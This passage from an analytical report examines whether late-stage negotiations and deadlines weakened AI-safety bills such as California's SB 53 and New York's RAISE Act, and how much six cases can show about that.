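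The clearest effect of too little time for scrutiny is mistakes, such as Illinois's odd clause on officials' access to audit reports and the outdated analysis prepared for the California Senate's final vote on SB 53. Legislators and their staff might have caught both with more time. But timing mistakes don't consistently favour industry. New York's slow schedule apparently left the stricter original RAISE Act in force for eight days.

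A deadline can protect a bill from being weakened further. California's trade groups were still asking for changes to SB 53 after 5 September 2025, when legislators had almost no time left to amend it. With another month, the groups might have won more, but the sponsors might also have restored the duty to report stolen model weights, so it is hard to know which side the deadline hurt more.

### How much six negotiations can show

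Four of the six negotiations ended with clearly looser terms than the earlier bill or law: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Colorado's SB 189. Illinois and the EU had mixed results. If each negotiation had an even chance of ending looser, at least four out of six would do so about 34% of the time. The count is therefore weak evidence that negotiations generally loosen terms, and it doesn't show what caused the loosening in these cases.

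The six are also not independent. Hochul copied California's text, Illinois copied much of New York's, and several companies and advocacy groups took part in more than one negotiation, so a change in OpenAI's position could affect three bills at once.

Whether a bill counts as weakened also depends on which draft it is compared with. The final RAISE Act is weaker than the June bill but stronger than Hochul's redline. Sponsors may also ask for more than they expect to get, so a bill that is loosened may end up with the terms they had in mind. Bills that died, such as Utah's HB 286, which never got a vote in the full House, are missing from the count because they have no final terms. Yet the Turkish experiment suggests that tight deadlines do most of their damage by causing failure.

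These cases show that late bargaining doesn't always loosen a bill, since Illinois kept its audits and New York's sponsors gained ground in the last days. A fairer test would need many more bills. California's appropriations committees decide hundreds at each suspense hearing, on subjects from housing to water. A researcher could compare the text of each bill before and after the hearing, and then compare the bills the governor had criticised with the rest.
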